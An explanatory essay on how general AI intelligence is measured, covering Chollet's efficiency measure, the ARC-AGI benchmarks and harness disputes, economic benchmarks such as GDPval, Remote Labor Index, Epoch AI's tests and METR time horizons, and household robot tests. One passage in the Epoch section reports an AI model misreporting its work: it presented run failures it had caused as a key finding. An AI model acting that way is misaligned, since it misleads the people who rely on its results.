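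Percentiles can hide this difference. Suppose 2 adults in 100 can program, and a system programs better than half of them. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent at programming in the 2023 grid. But it also outperforms the 98 adults who cannot program, so it is at the 99th percentile of a representative sample like the one Google DeepMind proposed in 2026.

Comparing an AI system with the best of humanity is also difficult in practice, because a sample of people is unlikely to include the world's best performer on each task. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. The result depends, too, on which tools the human participants may use. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

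Real profiles can be more uneven than the one in the table. By Todd's account, the models of early 2026 knew more languages than any human and did expert work on programming tasks that take several hours. They were worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating simple websites and dealing with people who tried to cheat them. If a system had to match people in every ability, these models would have failed against all four groups, because they fell below even the median adult in some abilities.

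## Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently

A system might match people in every ability on such a profile only because its developers had trained it on millions of similar problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that such a high score is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or building in their own knowledge of the task. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how skilled it already is. On this view, a child who plays decent chess after ten games may be more intelligent than a program that needed ten million games to play brilliantly.

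### Chollet's measure

Chollet compares what a system gets out of its training with what went into it. His formula uses three quantities, each of them a fraction of the information in a task's solution, meaning the shortest program that performs the task to a required standard:

- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already had when it began learning the task.
- Experience is the useful new information that the system receives while learning. Information it already had adds nothing.
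- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the training examples leave out. It is 0 if the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test, and close to 1 if the test requires almost entirely different behaviour.

The formula has this structure:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

For each task, it also averages over the courses of training that the system might receive, with more weight on the likelier ones.

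Suppose two systems reach the required standard on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The second had priors of 0.3 and needed experience of 0.6, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally, but on Chollet's measure the first is three times as efficient.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's weights, they depend on the shortest program for a task. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and decide how valuable each skill is. But a tester can apply the idea without the formula by choosing tasks that nobody has practised and that require only knowledge everyone has. Priors and experience are then roughly equal for all test-takers, so differences in skill mostly reflect differences in efficiency. This is harder to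 achieve with language models, because whatever they absorbed from their training text counts among their priors.

Efficiency matters most for tasks that developers did not foresee, so its importance depends partly on how many tasks they can prepare for. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Meeting these conditions is expensive, so on this account developers have to extend what models can do one field at a time, whereas people can reason about subjects that are new to them.

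### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the first version of his benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. People need about 30 seconds for a typical task.

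Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights (the numerical values inside its network) during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then brought large gains.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that often involve several steps. People need about 300 seconds per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation suspects that developers had by then trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not, so part of this progress may come from that training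 rather than from more efficient learning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

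The foundation's designers left letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. The first level of each game serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has already met. To win, a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. The designers also had programs play at random for up to a million steps to check that nobody could finish the later levels by luck.

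To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, with about 20 minutes to finish it. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. When it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. A typical person would do much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

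The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the person in the middle as the baseline. The level score is then

(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and a system needs 25, the ratio is 0.8, which is squared to give a score of 64%. A system that needs 40 actions would score 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try things blindly. The foundation stops a system that reaches five times the baseline, here 100 actions, because it could earn hardly any credit after that.

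Later levels carry more weight in the game score. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If the 64% score described above is for the fourth level, it adds about 17 points out of 100 to the game score. A system that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it uses.

The number of actions measures how much experience of the game a system needed, which is close to Chollet's idea. It doesn't include time or computing effort, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. The best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. A measure that included computing costs could rank people well ahead of a model that needs fewer moves.

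### Scores from March to November 2026

When the benchmark launched, every leading language model scored below 1%. A much smaller neural network had already scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a summer 2025 contest that used an early version of the benchmark. It learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen, then tried as many as it could in the hope of finding a solution. The foundation had wanted to encourage more efficient learning than this.

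Language models overtook that score within months. The table gives results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps secret but has to send to the companies' servers to test their models. The provider's harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
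| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) provides most of the standard scores from October and November, and the harness labels for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's own list of results gives 97.7% for Fable and 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but does not name the harness for either. Fable's 97.7% presumably came from the provider's harness, because Fable scored 81.2% with the standard one. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a model that scored between 97% and 100%, but no score above 81.2% is known to come from the standard harness.

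ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced new default instructions that explicitly invited models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the improvement between March and July may therefore come from better instructions, but they can hardly explain most of it, since Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%.

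Astra's results in September surprised even ARC Prize, which built the test and had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they finished. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player, not just the typical volunteer. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they work out the rules, to play about as efficiently as people.

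Judging from its notes, Astra seems to have done this more by working out each game's rules than by trying moves until something happened. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI began to question the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% even though it could finish commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. The company found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes on them, so Sol had to work the game out again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so about 40 screens could fill that space.

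OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because it had trained Sol to work with these settings and sold it that way.

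The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's model. The two figures come from different sets of games, and it is unclear which set is harder. The foundation's launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

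Chollet responded that harnesses are off limits if they are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He said general settings are acceptable if their developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all customers. He acknowledged that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but he could accept that as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

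An earlier experiment supports the first half of this rule. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the gain evidently came from the researchers' own ideas about the game. Memory settings that a company built for all its customers contain no such hints.

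ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and uses the same standard harness for every company. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

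Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. It scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The "none" setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from a fuller record of the game.

The provider's harness is fairer for comparing a model with people, because it lets the model keep its reasoning, much as the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, because it removes differences in the surrounding software. However, it may put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on reasoning that the harness discards.

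### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize's standard for AGI is the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, but the games cover only a small part of the range of human skills. Unlike most jobs, the games have rules that never change, actions that always have the same result in the same situation, and levels with a definite end.

The foundation had earlier put its standard differently, holding that AGI will exist when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). By that standard, beating ARC-AGI-3 removes one group of such tasks, and the foundation has to look for others. Finding a single such task can show that a system is not AGI, but researchers can never prove that a system is AGI. They can only report that a thorough search found no such tasks, and critics can always ask for a longer search.

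Some evidence in July suggested that skill at ARC-AGI-3 did not fully carry over even to similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Nobody can tell from Witness what Anthropic trained the model on, and these results predate Astra and the other models that scored above 97%.

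The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize is also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. These plans may conflict with the 2025 standard, because producing a new idea is not easy for most people. If ordinary volunteers can't do the new tasks, a system could fail them and still learn as well as the average adult.

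### The December contest

Unlike companies' models, which run in large data centres, entries in the foundation's annual contest have to run offline on limited hardware. Their results therefore give some idea of how little computing power the benchmarks require. In the 2026 results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December, four teams passed the 85% mark on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with 91.25%, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

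Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, but the benchmark's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The team also led at the end of June, with an entry that ARC Prize describes as a small open language model treating each game as a programming problem. The model turns the screen into variables, writes and runs Python code, makes a move and processes the result.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that another highly ranked entry, which had nine hours on a single graphics card for ARC-AGI-3, scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then record in files the rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the score to many separate design and training choices rather than any one idea.

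Chollet's rule for harnesses would exclude entries like these because the entrants built them for the benchmark. Their scores partly reflect the entrants' skill, but they do show that a good score no longer requires a data centre.

### Retention and transfer

People who completed an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of 8.1 minutes, whereas a new employee keeps learning for months. The employee needs continual learning, which means learning a series of tasks over time while keeping and reusing earlier lessons. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* applies the term to moving between levels of a game, where players have to reuse what they learned in earlier levels. A system could be good at continual learning on this small scale and still remember nothing the following week.

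The benchmark also leaves little room for transfer, the use of skills from one task in another. The foundation wanted each game to be new, so its designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This keeps players from preparing for the hidden games, but it also makes the rules of one game of little use in the next.

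David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed widely used measures of both abilities in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). The tester teaches a system several tasks in turn and, after each one, tests it on all of them. The table gives made-up scores for a system that learns task A in the first week, B in the second and C in the third.

| Task | Before any training | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 |
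|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 85 | 75 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 30 | 80 |

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier task between the moment the system learned it and the end. The score on A fell from 80 to 50 and the score on B from 85 to 75, so backward transfer is (−30 − 10) ÷ 2 = −20. The system forgot a good deal. Forward transfer is the average head start on tasks that the system has not yet learned. Just before the weeks in which the system learned them, B stood at 20 and C at 30, both up from 10, so forward transfer is (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15. Scoring each task only in the week the system learned it would give 80, 85 and 80, which would not show the forgetting.

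Neural networks are prone to this kind of forgetting. Training on a new task changes the weights that the old task relied on, and performance on the old task can collapse. Partly for this reason, developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged after release and have agents keep notes instead. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), by Junhao Zheng and colleagues, tested how well that works on linked series of tasks involving databases, operating systems and stores of facts. It found that simply showing an agent its past experience brought limited benefit, because much of that experience was irrelevant and it took up space in the context window.

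A more recent experiment had better results on a narrower question, whether notes from earlier play help a model replay the same games. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, published by Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games once without notes and three times with them. Without notes, it scored 96.15% and used 9,422 actions. With notes, it scored 100%, 94.81% and 100%, and used 16% to 24% fewer actions. The notes evidently helped, although one run with them scored lower than the run without. Because the games were the same each time, the experiment tested retention but not transfer to new tasks.

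*AI GameStore* (2026), by Lance Ying and colleagues, proposes testing learning on a much wider range of games, including every game that people have designed or could design for other people. The test would compare a system with human players who have had the same amount of experience. People invent games to exercise many different abilities, and new ones appear constantly, so developers would find it hard to train for the whole range. As a first step, Ying and colleagues made 100 simplified games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam. In most of them, the best of seven models scored less than 10% of the human average.

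Those scores are from early 2026, when models also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so they are a poor guide to what that autumn's models could do. The first experiment also used only short episodes of play. The proposal could cover learning over weeks, since some games take people that long to master, but someone would have to pay for the players' time and the computing.

### Whether notes count as learning

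Frieder's agents play ARC-AGI-3 without changing any weights in response to a test game. They keep everything they learn about the game in their context or files. The contest winners of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which does change the weights. Both kinds of system get better at a task with experience. Chollet's measure depends on how much information a system needed to reach a given skill, regardless of whether the system stores that information in its weights or in text.

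Notes have practical limits, however. An agent has to find the right note when it needs it and reread it each time, and it can only record what it can put into words or code. People stop consulting the instructions once they have learned to drive. An agent can partly imitate this by saving working programs as well as notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that can create and edit stored skills, memories and helper agents during a game. A separate component also revises them whenever the agent loses or completes a level.

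Agno's experiment shows another difficulty. Agno also gave GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to other models, and with them xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 89.31% on the public games, compared with 2.11% on ARC Prize's own list. The two tests used different games and software, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the notes. Still, Grok had not done the exploring that produced them. In Chollet's terms, the notes raised its priors, much as a published walkthrough helps someone who is stuck in a video game.

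An agent's notes can contain the solution to a task without making the agent any better at learning. A fairer test of learning would let an agent keep its notes from a hundred games, then give new games with unfamiliar rules to both that agent and a copy without the notes. If the agent with notes needed fewer actions than the copy, it would have learned something about how to learn.

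## Doing the work people are paid for

A system meets the economic criterion for general intelligence by doing the work that employers and clients pay people to do, however it acquired the skill. Employers likewise usually care more about whether a job gets done well than about how much practice the worker needed to learn it. Testers also have less to decide when choosing tasks, because employers and clients have already decided which ones are worth paying for.

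### The employment test and OpenAI's charter

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes his premise that machines with true human-level intelligence "should be able to do many of the things humans" can do. Jobs are among those things, so Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The last two require physical work, which a language model can't do even if it might draft a financial examiner's report.

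OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter requires systems to do better than people at "most" of this work, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work and let the fraction of jobs rise gradually. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that are less concerned with AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter's wording is still the best-known economic definition, but each part of it leaves something undefined.

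A model that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct is not working **autonomously**, but people at work also get instructions, ask questions and have their mistakes corrected. Ruling out all supervision would hold the system to a stricter standard than employers set for people. It is fairer to read "autonomous" as needing no more supervision than a competent person in the same job.

A system can **outperform** people on quality, speed or cost, and may do so on one but not another. A robot that folds towels at 60% of human speed folds fewer than a person in an hour, but if it works 20 hours a day, it folds 50% more than a person does in an eight-hour shift.

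The charter does not say whether "most" work should be measured by jobs, hours or wages. In an economy where office work takes up 40% of the hours and earns 60% of the wages, a system that did all the office work and nothing else would be doing most of the work by wages but not by hours. A different system could do 60% of the tasks in every job, which is most of the work, and still be unable to replace any worker completely.

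A criterion that counts only **economically valuable** work includes childcare by a paid nanny but excludes childcare by an unpaid parent, though both take the same abilities.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to the criterion. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects came mainly from freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring online workers, and on average took 28.9 hours and cost $633. One was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which took 60 hours, and another was an arrangement of the song *Singing in the Rain* for specified instruments.

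An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgment over detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item on a list and still fall short of professional standards.

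In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Poor tools may explain some of the early failures. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more programs, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models.

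Even 41.3% is less than "most", and the projects leave out much paid work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved physical labour, dealing with other people, or work that is hard to inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. The set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The automation rate also gives small and large projects equal weight. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so an agent could complete most of the projects and earn much less than half of the money. For this reason, the benchmark also reports the dollar value of each agent's completed projects.

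GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks to represent 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals need about seven hours per task. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the results in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, winning 60% of comparisons and tying in 14%.

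On these tasks, an AI system was already outperforming professionals most of the time, as the charter requires. The objection is that the tasks are much better defined than jobs. The system gets what it needs from the prompt, attached files and the web, and it submits its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. An office worker has to find the right files among many, follow company policy and work out what the client actually wants. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on such benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

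### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham's review, came closer to a real workplace by testing models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the work if an employee had submitted it.

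Meeting 65% of the requirements can be worth much less than doing 65% of the job, as one of Astra's mistakes shows. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone relying on the results would have had to notice the error and rerun the experiment.

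The November round had the same outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the standard Epoch expects of a contractor.

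The models passed none of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch selects them. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an organisation removes each task once a model can do it, the models will always fail everything that remains. The average scores are therefore a better measure of progress than the number of passes. The tasks also come from a single research group, whose work is a small and unusual sample of what people do for a living.

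### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take human experts. It gives a model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, and *b* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in the expert's working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

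In 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. On the curve through these two points, which has a *b* of about 0.8, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks that take an expert about half a minute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The higher percentages matter most to an employer, though, since few people would keep an assistant who failed at half of their tasks.

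Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the models were becoming harder to measure.

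The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) points out that if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on easy tasks.

Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

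Another objection concerns the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for the models it discussed, many of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems. AI companies train their models specifically for such tasks, and one or two extra successes could lengthen the horizon considerably. A long horizon is good evidence that a model can do this kind of software work, but weaker evidence that it can do the job of a receptionist or an architect.

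### Why the results differ

The table compares these tests and adds APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that Brand and Burnham also reviewed.

| Test | Work | Average human time | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
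| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI grader finds the required facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | 29 hours | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| METR time horizon | Software tasks | Varies widely | The work passes METR's scoring | 50% on tasks of about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
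| Epoch AI's own work | Research, writing and graphics | – | The work meets the standard for staff | No task passed (six models, November 2026) |

The results come from different months, so some of the variation is due to progress in AI. But results also vary widely for the same model. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, 30% of the two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents and 4% of the freelance projects. Human working time is evidently a poor way to compare how hard tasks in different subjects are for AI. Many freelance projects take days because people have to adjust hundreds of visual details, and models have been weaker with images and sound than with text.

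Similarly, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, but the model completed roughly 21% of freelance projects. Most office work requires the ability to operate a program, but a client who pays for a design also needs the design to be good.

The grading method also matters. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Software can pass automatic checks and still be badly documented or hard to maintain. Models tend to be strongest where a program can check the answer, partly because developers can then train them on enormous numbers of graded attempts. METR (2026) judged an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) to be a substantial step up on such tasks, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research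 and development.

Finally, the tests differ in how strictly they define success. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of Epoch's requirements on average but passed no task, because a task fails if it has even one serious flaw that somebody would have to fix. A lenient measure can show whether the output is useful as a draft, and a strict one whether it can go straight to a client. The stricter measures fit the charter's word "autonomous" better, but even they mostly score single attempts, which are weak evidence of whether a system would do equally well every day.

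### Coffee, college and household robots

None of these tests covers cleaning, cooking or roofing, but two other well-known proposals do require physical skill. The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had not seen before. The robot would have to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, then work out how to use the coffee machine. Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and earn a degree. MIRI ranks this as probably harder than the coffee test, and the employment test as harder still.

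Robots in 2026 are useful in some workplaces but some way from passing any of these tests. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks. Two were in full commercial use: picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility, and underwater inspection. Food delivery and carrying people through buildings were in pilot use. The other ten, as the paper defined them, had not got beyond the laboratory, although one company's robot had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients. Cooking simple meals, the nearest equivalent to the coffee test, was at an early research stage. Robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had made a pasta dish or a salad.

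The main obstacle was getting robots to work with new objects and in new places. A factory can keep everything in the same position, while every kitchen is different and changes from day to day. The best household robots had begun to handle this variation. A model from the company Physical Intelligence could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. But most demonstrations took place in settings developers had prepared, and Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks.

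Still, progress has surprised some specialists. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these challenges at about 52%.

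### Whether general intelligence needs a body

People disagree about whether failing the coffee test counts against a system's intelligence or only against its usefulness in a kitchen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that an intelligent system's concepts must be grounded in sensing and acting in the physical world. On this view, a language model that has read thousands of descriptions of pouring water has learned how people write about pouring, so its knowledge should fail in situations nobody has described.

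The usual reply is that a person paralysed from the neck down can't make coffee either, and nobody doubts that person's general intelligence. This shows that a mind can be general without being able to move, but not that it could become general without ever having had a body. A paralysed person can still see and hear, and may have spent years walking around and handling things. The disagreement is therefore mostly about learning, and robots provide some evidence on it.

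Holson points out that developers now start from models trained on text, images and perhaps video, and that these models already contain a lot of information about teapots and water before the robot first moves. If learning without a body makes it easier to learn with one, the two kinds of knowledge cannot be entirely separate. But Holson also says that listing the steps for making tea was always easy, and that the hard part is picking up the teapot and filling it.

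Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found something similar when it had language models supervise a separate program that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. The combination did worse than the program alone, though with the best supervisors it came close. The strongest language models did help on tasks the program could not do by itself. General knowledge evidently helps somewhat with physical work but does not replace practice.

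The way developers train robots suggests that their failures come from poor control rather than clumsy hands. A person performs the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and the model learns from these demonstrations. If a person can do the task through the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough for that task. A fair coffee test could make the same comparison by having a person control an identical robot in the same unfamiliar kitchen.

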